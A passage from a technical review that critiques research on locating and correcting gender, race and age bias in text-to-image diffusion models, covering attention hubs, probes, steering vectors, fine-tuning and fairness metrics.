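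Chen and colleagues based the early, middle and late roles described earlier on the hubs' attention patterns. In FLUX.1-dev, they classify layer 2 as an early hub, layer 18 as the middle hub and layer 54 as a late hub. In Stable Diffusion 3, they classify layers 0 and 1 as early hubs, layer 3 as the middle hub and the layers from 19 onward as late hubs. In their account, the middle hubs take in the demographic concept. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev showed little attention activity, and they suggest that feed-forward layers process the concept there. The middle hub in Stable Diffusion 3 is the fourth of 24 blocks, so "middle" describes a supposed role more than a depth.

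The evidence for the early and late roles comes from a "globality" score. Let $P(i)$ be the share of all image-to-image attention that position $i$ receives, and $N$ the number of positions. Then

$$G = \frac{-\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)}{\log N}.$$

With 1,024 positions, $G$ is 1 if they all receive equal attention and 0.5 if 32 of them share all the attention equally. But a layer in which each position attends only to its neighbour also scores about 1, because every position still receives an equal share. High globality therefore doesn't establish that a layer moves information across the picture.

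The measure for the middle hubs multiplies the attention from each image position to the demographic word by the length of that word's value vector. It may show where a network takes in "female" from "female doctor", but it can't be computed for "doctor" alone, which contains no demographic word. The proposed role of the middle hubs is therefore unsupported when the prompt leaves the attribute unstated.

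The comparison between self-attention and cross-attention is also hard to carry over to models with joint attention. In FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, one softmax divides each image token's attention between text and image, so more weight on the word "doctor" means less on the rest of the picture. A researcher can still split the attention output into the parts that came from image tokens and from text tokens, but FAIRFLOW's patching replaces whole blocks and doesn't make that split.

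### From stated pairs to neutral prompts

To change implicit choices, Chen and colleagues learned one steering vector for each hub from pairs of prompts that named the attribute. Training rewarded vectors that brought the source run's hub activations and denoising output close to the target's, and penalised long vectors. At generation time, they add vector $v_l$ to the image activations $h_l$ with strength $\alpha$, then rescale the result to its original length:

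$$\tilde h_l = \frac{\lVert h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l + \alpha v_l\rVert}\,(h_l + \alpha v_l)$$

They trained the vectors on 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others, with the prompt "a photo of a face of a {occupation}" and six seeds each. Their fairness score runs from 0, when the pictures show only one group, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. For two groups, the score is twice the rarer group's share of the pictures.

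| Model and layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, none | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| FLUX.1-dev, hubs | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, none | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, "bottom" layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, hubs | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

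A gender score of 0.6 corresponds to a 70–30 split, more balanced than the roughly 96–4 split in FLUX.1-dev. The true balance may be better still. If Chen and colleagues score each occupation separately and average the results, even a model equally likely to show a man or a woman in each picture would score only about 0.69, because six random pictures usually don't split evenly.

On FLUX.1-dev, FAIRFLOW scored higher than all four other debiasing methods tested. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion reached 0.648 for gender, but its images matched their prompts much less well and lost considerable quality.

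Vectors learned only from stated attributes thus substantially changed unstated ones, on occupations absent from the training pairs. That would be surprising if the network handled stated and unstated attributes separately. The result depended heavily on how the vectors were learned, however. Taking the difference between the activations of the two runs gave a gender score of 0.090, no better than the unmodified model. The use of stated attributes doesn't explain this failure, because the successful vectors also came from stated pairs.

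The comparison of layers gives weaker support to the idea of hubs, because random layers achieved 65% to 72% of the improvement that the hubs did. If Chen and colleagues drew six of the 24 layers without excluding the hubs, a random set would contain one or two hubs on average, which would explain some of its improvement. It is unclear which layers "bottom" refers to. If it means the layers with the lowest patching scores, then hubs beat random layers and random layers beat the bottom ones, as expected from their scores. If it means the first layers in the network, the set probably includes hubs 0, 1 and 3, yet it did worse than random layers. The study compared layers only on Stable Diffusion 3, so the four sharper peaks in FLUX.1-dev haven't been tested this way.

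### Text that drifts towards the stereotype

Chen and colleagues also tracked the text tokens of Stable Diffusion 3 in three runs from the same seed. One prompt named only an occupation, one added the stereotypical attribute, and one added the opposite attribute. The neutral prompt's text features quickly became more similar to those of the stereotypical prompt than to those of the opposite prompt, and stayed that way. They interpret this as a feedback loop. When the picture starts to look like a man, joint attention carries that information into the text tokens, which then make the picture look more like a man.

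The drift alone doesn't establish a loop. The text tokens also attend to one another, and the blocks' own weights could move "doctor" towards "male doctor" whatever the picture showed. The encoder may also contribute. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, encoded captions about a "person" were closer to those about a "man" before denoising began.

A second result is better evidence that the image affects the text. Steering only the image tokens moved the neutral prompt's text features away from the stereotype. Since the steering vectors were not applied to the text tokens, the change must have come from the image through joint attention. Whether the altered text then has much effect on the picture is still an open question. The denoiser receives the encoded prompt again at every step, so a change in the text tokens lasts only until that step ends, and any lasting effect has to pass through the latent.

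Sorting the neutral runs by outcome would test whether the feedback loop between the picture and the text features also acts on an unstated attribute. If it does, the text features should move towards "female doctor" when the prompt "doctor" happens to produce a woman. If they drift towards "male doctor" as far as they do when it produces a man, the drift comes from the prompt and the weights, not from the picture.

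### Whether a probe can tell the two apart

Zaleska and colleagues offer direct evidence that diffusion models use separate mechanisms for stated and unstated attributes. They generated images from the prompt "a photo of a person" and used CLIP to find those that showed, for example, a man. They then generated images from "a photo of a man" and trained linear probes on the activations from both groups to detect whether the prompt had specified a man.

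| Prompt compared with "a photo of a person" | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a man" | 70.4% | 62.1% |
| "a photo of a woman" | 73.4% | 70.5% |
| "a photo of an older person" | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| "a photo of a younger person" | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| "a photo of a dark hair person" | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| "a photo of a light hair person" | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| "a photo of a happy person" | 80.4% | 79.3% |
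| "a photo of a sad person" | 73.7% | 56.8% |

They compare these accuracies with a chance level of 50% and conclude that default choices and explicit instructions work through different mechanisms. The accuracies do show a shift in the distribution of activations, but any change of wording would probably cause one. Every cross-attention layer receives different vectors for "man" than for "person", so the activations will differ somewhat even if the network handles gender the same way in both cases.

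The images may also differ. A prompt for "a dark hair person" might produce a closer view of the hair than a prompt for "a person" that happens to produce dark hair. A woman may look more stereotypically feminine when the prompt asks for a woman than when it leaves gender unstated. A probe could detect either difference.

The accuracy for "man" is strikingly low. If the two groups are equally large and the probe's scores are normally distributed, 62% means that the groups' averages are only about 0.6 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.1 for "woman". The smaller gap for "man" makes sense for a model that draws men about nine times in ten, since "a photo of a person" is then almost a request for a man. One could equally cite the first row as evidence that the network represents stated and unstated men in much the same way.

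A control with two neutral wordings, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of somebody", would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from wording alone. If a probe could distinguish these two prompts 62% of the time among pictures of men, the result for "man" would not be evidence about mechanisms.

### Steering vectors from general and specific prompts

A better test is whether what a probe learns from stated gender also works on unstated gender. Zaleska and colleagues trained one set of gender probes on general prompts and another on specific prompts that named a woman or a man, then used each set's weights to steer. They kept the layers, strength and starting step the same. The table also includes their gender result from their main comparison of debiasing methods.

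| Source of the steering vectors | FD | FID | Similarity to original pictures | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 0.089 | 119.45 | 0.883 | 0.613 |
| Specific prompts | 0.087 | 122.08 | 0.850 | 0.614 |
| Main gender result | 0.087 | 122.08 | 0.850 | 0.614 |

(FID measures the distance between generated pictures and a set of real photographs, and lower is better.)

The last two rows agree on all four measures, which is very unlikely for separate runs. The simplest explanation is that the main gender result came from vectors trained on prompts that named the gender, although the paper presents its method as avoiding such prompts. Alternatively, someone may have swapped the labels in the comparison. In that case, general prompts would have altered the pictures more, and the advantage the paper claims for them would reverse. Zaleska and colleagues say the sample pictures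 in the supplement look more natural with vectors from general prompts, which favours the first explanation.

The debiasing claim holds under either explanation, because the two FD values differ by only 0.002. For a single prompt, that is a difference of about 0.14 percentage points in the split between men and women. The result weakens the case for a separate mechanism more, because a direction learned from stated gender corrected the imbalance in unstated gender just as well as one learned from implicit choices. But both sets of vectors went into the same layers, so the test doesn't show whether specific prompts would have led to a different choice of layers.

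The specific prompts differ in more than gender, so the difference in similarity to the original pictures (0.883 against 0.850) may not come from stating gender alone. Among the eleven examples in the supplement, four of the six that describe women mention lighting, such as "soft lighting" and "warm sunset light", while none of the five that describe men do. If the full set is similar, a probe trained on it would learn a direction that mixes being a woman with soft or warm light, and steering along it would change the lighting as well as the person. Two of the examples also say "girl" and "boy", which adds age as another difference.

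The door experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues, described earlier, complements this test by comparing components instead of directions. The components they found using stated door colours also changed the door's colour when it was unstated, though much of that effect was not specific to colour.

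## Whether changing the best-separating layers changes the choice

A layer that separates the options well might not control the choice. Zaleska and colleagues test this by steering the best-separating layers along the directions their probes learned.

### From the probe's weights to a push

The probes work on standardised activations, so their weights first have to go back into the layer's own units. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of channel $j$, and $\tilde w$ the fitted weights. Then

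$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde H + b = \sum_j \tilde w_j\,\frac{H_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} + b = \sum_j \frac{\tilde w_j}{\sigma_j}\,H_j + \text{constant},$$

so channel $j$ has a weight of $w_j = \tilde w_j/\sigma_j$ in the original units. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push:

$$s_{l,t} = \frac{w_{l,t}}{\lVert w_{l,t}\rVert}, \qquad H'_{l,t} = H_{l,t} + \alpha\, s_{l,t}$$

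Each selected layer has its own vector for each step, and every position in the image receives the same one. The probe's input, the average over positions, therefore also shifts by $\alpha s$. Because $s$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the probe's boundary, this changes the image's signed distance from the boundary by exactly $\alpha$.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zaleska and colleagues use a strength $\alpha$ of 10 towards "man" and −10 towards "woman", in four layers at once. They use 8 for age, 10 for "Asian" and "Indian", and 15 for "black". They chose each strength separately. Larger values tended to balance the outcomes better, but very large ones produced visible artefacts.

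The effective push is larger than these numbers. Steering applies only to the pass with the prompt, and classifier-free guidance multiplies that pass's prediction by the guidance scale, so at a scale of 7.5, a change of $\Delta$ in that prediction changes the combined prediction by $7.5\,\Delta$. The push also repeats at every step from step 15 onwards. A success is therefore weak evidence of how much the layer contributes in an ordinary run.

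### Why a direction that predicts may not produce

Suppose one channel holds $y + n$, where $y$ is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and $n$ is the brightness of the background, which is the same on average for men and women. A second channel holds only $n$. The best linear probe recovers $y$ by subtracting the second channel from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. Steering towards "man" along those weights raises the first channel and lowers the second. If later layers use the second channel to set the background's brightness, the background gets darker. Steering along the difference between the two groups' averages, $(2, 0)$, doesn't change the second channel.

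Undoing the standardisation adds another distortion. If two unrelated channels separate men from women equally well, their standardised weights are equal. But if one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 10, the narrow channel's weight is 100 times as large in the original units. A push of 10 then moves the narrow channel by about 100 standard deviations and the wide one by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, whereas in real pictures men and women differ by the same number of standard deviations in both. The channels of one layer are unlikely to be this unequal, but the push is always skewed towards those that vary little.

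A direction can also predict an attribute perfectly without influencing it. For example, if no later layer uses the first channel, changing that channel has no effect on the image.

Zaleska and colleagues call the probe's direction "optimal" for changing the choice. It is the shortest push that moves the probe's score by a given amount, but they don't compare it with any other kind of direction in the same layers. The difference between group averages would be an easy alternative to test, though it might do worse. (In FAIRFLOW, plain differences between activations failed to change the gender balance.)

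Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, choose a direction by its effect on the denoiser instead. They generate pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a female face", add noise to them, and ask the frozen model to remove the noise with the prompt "a photo of a face". During this test they add a vector $c$ to the mid-block's output and adjust it to minimise

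$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^+, t, p^-, c)\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t^+$ is the noisy picture of a woman and $p^-$ is the prompt without the word "female". The prompt no longer supplies the gender, so $c$ can lower the error by supplying it. A vector found this way has to affect the network's output, which a probe's weights don't. It may still pick up whatever else the pictures of women have in common.

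Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that directions taken from a classifier also change other things in the picture. In P2, the model of celebrity faces, they edited the raw mid-block channels that their gender classifier relied on most. This reduced FD from 0.226 to 0.072 but made the pictures noticeably worse, raising FID from 33.4 to 41.7. Editing the sparse features that the same classifier relied on gave an FD of 0.002 and an FID of 31.9. In both cases the classifier relied on something that controls gender, but the raw channels also affected other parts of the picture.

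### Whether the choice of layers matters

In the clearest test of the ranking, Zaleska and colleagues used SDXL to generate 100 pictures from the prompt "a photo of the USA president" and steered them towards Barack Obama in the 20 best-separating self-attention layers, 20 random ones, or all 70.

| Layers steered | Pictures showing Obama | Similarity to original pictures | Classifier's average confidence |
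|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 83% | 0.893 | 0.917 |
| Random 20 | 51% | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 | 0.879 |

The 32-point gap between the top layers and the random ones is about five standard errors, so chance in the sample of pictures can't explain it. The choice of random layers could still matter, because the table gives only one result for them. If the draw didn't exclude the top layers, it would include about six of them on average, making the random set look better than a set of poor layers.

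We don't know how many of the 100 pictures would have shown Obama without steering. He is one of three presidents the model typically draws for this prompt, so the share could be substantial. The table below shows what proportion of the other pictures each intervention would have converted to Obama, assuming steering never turned Obama into someone else.

| Share showing Obama without steering | Converted by random 20 | Converted by top 20 | Converted by all 70 |
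|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 81% | 90% |
| 33% | 27% | 75% | 87% |
| 50% | 2% | 66% | 82% |

Changing the top layers was more effective than changing random ones in every row. But changing random layers could be nearly half as effective as changing all the layers together, or have almost no effect, and those results would support very different views of how concentrated the choice is in particular layers.

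The similarity scores are hard to compare because the success rates differ. A picture that steering fails to change stays close to the original and raises the average similarity, which probably explains part of the high score for random layers. Steering all 70 layers also applies 3.5 times as many pushes as steering 20, if the strength per layer is the same. A gentler push in all the layers might convert 83% of the pictures with no more damage than steering the top 20 caused. One could settle this by varying $\alpha$ for each set of layers and comparing success rates at equal similarity. Zaleska and colleagues show examples at several strengths, in which steering the top 20 layers preserves the pictures better, but they give numbers for only one strength.

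Another problem with using low-ranking layers as a control is that each layer's steering direction comes from its own probe. A layer with an inaccurate probe therefore gets a poor direction, but it might still control the choice if pushed in a better one. Swapping activations between runs, as Yamamoto and colleagues did with components, avoids this problem because it needs no steering direction.

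For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the layers are compared only through pictures. Steering the three best layers changes the attribute cleanly, while steering the three worst layers, or all layers, produces severe artefacts. Those artefacts could partly come from the scale of the activations, because a push of $\alpha = 10$ has a larger relative effect in a layer whose activations are small. A fair test would set $\alpha$ relative to the spread of each layer's activations.

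The result for FLUX is easier to interpret because Zaleska and colleagues report the shares of women and men without steering. Steering ten selected blocks towards "woman" raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering them towards "man" raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. If no picture changed the wrong way, steering converted about 95% of the men and 92% of the women. Similarity to the originals was 0.869 for "woman" and 0.831 for "man", where a lower score is expected because more pictures had to change. These blocks can clearly control gender in both directions, but it is unclear whether ten other blocks would do as well, because Zaleska and colleagues again show random and low-ranking blocks only in sample pictures. The choice of blocks may also matter less here than in a U-Net's attention layers, since each block passes on a running sum and a vector added early can persist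 through all the later blocks.

### What an FD of 0.564 means

The remaining tests report Fairness Discrepancy. With $K$ options, observed shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and an even target,

$$\text{FD} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2}.$$

For two options this reduces to $\sqrt{2}\,|p - \tfrac12|$. An FD of 0.564 therefore puts $p$ 0.399 away from one half, a split of about 90 to 10. An FD of 0.087 means a split of about 56 to 44.

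FD reaches its worst possible value, $\sqrt{1 - 1/K}$, when every picture shows the same one of the $K$ options. That maximum is 0.707 for two genders, 0.816 for three age groups and 0.866 for four race groups, so the same FD represents a different degree of imbalance for each attribute. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts at 0.752 for age, close to the maximum. If the young and old groups are equally rare, that score means about 95% of the people are adults. Its score of 0.558 for race would mean about 73% are white, if the other three groups are equally common at about 9% each.

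Shi and colleagues compute FD separately for doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 pictures each, and average the results. Zaleska and colleagues report identical scores for the unmodified model, so they almost certainly used the same prompts. Two of the four occupations usually produce men and two usually produce women. The 90 to 10 split therefore describes how one-sided a typical occupation is, not how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a man for "a photo of a person". Pooling the prompts could hide the problem. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, a standard set of occupation prompts produced 53% men overall in the same model because opposing stereotypes cancelled out.

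The shares also come from the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. A face that FairFace rates as 50% male counts as half male and half female, so a method could lower FD by making faces ambiguous.

### Steering and retraining the two kinds of attention

Zaleska and colleagues then compared self-attention with cross-attention in the same transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They steered after either the self-attention or the cross-attention layers and, in separate experiments, fine-tuned one type or the other. The table gives FD.

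| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |

Steering after self-attention worked much better than steering after cross-attention for all three attributes. The two kinds of steering changed the pictures by similar amounts, so a stronger push doesn't seem to be the reason. For gender, similarity to the originals was 0.856 and 0.863, respectively. The largest gap was for race, at 0.840 and 0.856. Steering after cross-attention still shifted the gender split from about 90/10 to about 76/24.

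The comparison seems to show that self-attention is where gender can be changed, but both vectors go into the same running sum. Let $r_1 = r_0 + a$ be the sum after self-attention, $c(\cdot)$ the output that cross-attention computes from the sum it receives, and $v_s$ and $v_c$ the vectors from the two probes. After both layers, the sum is

$$r_1 + v_s + c(r_1 + v_s) \quad\text{or}\quad r_1 + c(r_1) + v_c.$$

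If the two vectors were the same, the only difference would be whether cross-attention computed its output before or after the vector was added. Later layers would receive the vector either way. The large gap in FD must therefore come from how cross-attention responds to the added vector or from differences between the vectors. The second cause is likely, because the cross-attention probes were less accurate and so probably gave worse directions. Adding the self-attention vector after cross-attention would separate the two explanations. If FD for gender still fell to about 0.085, self-attention would be the better place to find the vector but no better as a place to add it.

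Fine-tuning changes the layers' weights, so it doesn't depend on a probe's direction. Zaleska and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. They paired the training images with general prompts, as before. Fine-tuning cross-attention worked better for age and race. Fine-tuning self-attention worked better for gender but left age slightly more unbalanced than it was before fine-tuning.

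These effects are all small. The best gender result, 0.463, is still about an 83 to 17 split. Choosing the layers carefully rather than at random also made little difference in the earlier comparison, lowering FD by 0.03 to 0.05. That comparison used cross-attention layers chosen by prompt injection, so it doesn't test whether the probes pick good layers for fine-tuning.

The paper is also unclear about which layers produced its main fine-tuning results. The results match the cross-attention row on every measure, but according to the supplement, fine-tuning for gender and age used the same layers as steering, which were self-attention layers. If the two rows were swapped by mistake, cross-attention is better for gender and self-attention is better for age and race. Either way, neither type is best for all three attributes.

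A different fine-tuning method gives stronger evidence about cross-attention. Shen, Du and colleagues fine-tune the text encoder with a loss that pushes the mix of outcomes towards a target. When Shi and colleagues tested the released model, they measured an FD of 0.050 for gender, about a 54 to 46 split. As with LightFair, the new encoder acts only through cross-attention, so changing the input to those layers is enough to remove almost all of the gender imbalance.

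The steering results support the claim that probes on self-attention output supply good directions for changing a person's gender, age or race partway through a run. They don't show that self-attention made the choice in the unmodified run, or how much the text contributed to the proportions, so the claim that self-attention is the "true locus" of implicit choices is too strong.

### The comparison with other debiasing methods

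Zaleska and colleagues compare steering with five existing methods, using the scores Shi and colleagues published for those methods. Latent editing, which follows Kwon, Jeong and Uh, adds a learned vector to the mid-block. In *Balancing Act* (2024), Parihar, Bhat and colleagues apply their mid-block guidance to a whole batch at once.

| Method | FD, gender | FD, age | FD, race | Similarity, gender | Similarity, age | Similarity, race |
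|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by Zaleska and colleagues | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 0.850 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 0.850 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Learned vectors by Li and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 0.806 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| *Balancing Act* | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.826 |
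| Latent editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 0.825 | 0.853 | 0.880 |

Probe-based steering reduces FD by 85% for gender, 82% for age and 52% for race. It ranks third for every attribute, so the abstract's claim of superior debiasing is too strong. DiffLens does better on gender and age, the learned vectors on age and race, and text-encoder fine-tuning on gender and race. But each of those methods does clearly worse than probe-based steering on the third attribute, and only probe-based steering does fairly well on all three.

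It also keeps pictures close to the originals. Its similarity of 0.920 for age is the highest in the table, and it matches DiffLens for gender and race. Shi and colleagues caution against judging a method by similarity alone, because one that barely changes the pictures will score well. The cross-attention fine-tuning described above is an example, with a similarity of 0.919 for gender but an FD of 0.535.

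The table is less useful for judging whether layer selection helps. Shi and colleagues restricted every method they ran, except fine-tuning, to the mid-block, whereas probe-based steering uses two to four layers. Its advantage over latent editing could come from selecting good layers, using more layers or finding better vectors. DiffLens got better results for gender and age using the mid-block alone.

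The poor age score for text-encoder fine-tuning should also be read cautiously, because the released model may not have been trained to balance age. The same model supplied the pictures for all three attributes, which is why its similarity is 0.878 for each.

### A random draw for each batch

The balance behind a low FD comes from a random number generator, so a low FD doesn't show that steering repaired the model's tendency to draw men as doctors. For each batch of pictures, Zaleska and colleagues pick one option with equal probability and push the whole batch towards it. For race, they push a quarter of the batches towards "black", a quarter towards "Indian" and a quarter towards "Asian". They don't push the rest, because the model already draws mostly white people. Age works the same way, with no push for "adult". DiffLens also picks one option per batch, and Li and colleagues pick a vector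 with equal probability.

Let $q_w$ be the share of women after a push towards "woman" and $q_m$ the share of men after a push towards "man". Over many batches, the share of women is

$$\frac{q_w + (1 - q_m)}{2}.$$

FD can miss failures that the separate success rates show. The FLUX success rates of 98% and 95% would give 51.5% women and an FD of only 0.02. But success rates of 70% in both directions would give exactly 50% women and an FD of zero, even though the push failed in three pictures out of ten.

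The random draw also adds chance variation. If each batch contains ten pictures and steering never fails, the 500 pictures per prompt require 50 random draws, which will usually split unevenly between the genders. The expected FD is then about 0.08, very close to the reported 0.087. Averaging over four prompts leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the difference between 0.087 for probe-based steering and 0.046 for DiffLens could be due to chance. With smaller batches, chance would explain less of the difference. Zaleska and colleagues don't give the batch size, but repeating the test with several sets of random draws would show how much chance affects FD.

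A user who requested one batch of doctors would get nearly all women or nearly all men, and the mix would even out only over many batches. *Balancing Act* instead aims for the target mix within each batch.

So the steering results show that the options can be reached on demand. Without the random draw, the unmodified tendency returns. A constant push of the right size, applied to every run of a prompt, would come closer to a repair. In the earlier toy model, where a run produces a man if $u + m > 0$, this push would cancel the prompt's contribution $m$, so the noise $u$ alone would determine whether each picture shows a man. But the right push differs between prompts, and one that balances doctors would make nurses even more one-sided. The random draw doesn't require knowing each prompt's bias in advance.

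### Using probes to search for biased prompts

Probes can also help find out which prompts are biased. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* introduces Bias-Guided Prompt Search, which leaves the image model's activations alone and changes the prompt. A language model writes a description of a person one token at a time, with instructions not to mention gender. At each token, the search generates 100 candidate continuations and keeps the ten with the highest scores on

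$$J(a, p) = \log P(p) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid p, z_i)\right).$$

$P(p)$ is the language model's probability for the prompt, which favours natural wording. The other term averages a mid-block classifier's probability for the target attribute $a$ over $K = 10$ noise samples, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky sample. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the classifier counts. One prompt takes about 20,000 passes through the U-Net, or 2.4 minutes on an H100 graphics card.

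Each search produced 100 prompts. After discarding those that revealed the gender, the researchers generated ten pictures from each remaining prompt and labelled them with a separate image classifier. The table shows the share of pictures with the target gender, first for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then for two debiased versions of it.

| Source of prompts | Original: men | Original: women | Fine-tuned text encoder: men | Fine-tuned text encoder: women | DiffLens: men | DiffLens: women |
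|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 69% | 27% | 59% | 36% | 44% | 56% |
| Language model told to bias subtly | 85% | 46% | 73% | 41% | 46% | 65% |
| Search with $\lambda = 100$ | 91% | 66% | 76% | 42% | 67% | 71% |

The search beat both alternatives in every column, though by only one point for women in the fine-tuned model. Some of the prompts it found contain small, plausible details. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%, and a prompt about a doctor with compassionate eyes and a warm smile produced 85% women.

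The mid-block probe guided the search, but a different classifier was used to evaluate the finished pictures, so prompts that raise the probe's score also change the pictures. These prompts never name a gender, which is hard to reconcile with cross-attention being neutral whenever the gender word is missing.

Some of the prompts reveal the attribute they were meant to leave unspecified. In the original model, the search with $\lambda = 100$ produced such prompts 16% to 17% of the time, compared with 1% for the language model alone. The check that removed them relied on a language model, and one published example still describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

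Both debiased versions remained sensitive to descriptions outside the usual test prompts, so a low FD on four occupations doesn't show that the bias is fixed. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained the debiased text encoder for another 2,000 steps on either the discovered prompts or ordinary occupation prompts. When they searched again for prompts that favour men, the model trained on the discovered prompts drew 47% men, against 71% for the one trained on ordinary prompts.

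The search was less successful on diffusion transformers. For FLUX, a language model told to bias its prompts reached 81% men and 68% women, while the best searches reached 68% and 53%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed the same pattern. To save computation, these searches used one noise sample per candidate instead of ten, which makes the classifier's guidance much noisier. They also used the middle transformer block, with no evidence that it separates women from men better than other blocks. Repeating the search with the block that scores highest on a layer map would test in practice whether the map picks a better block.
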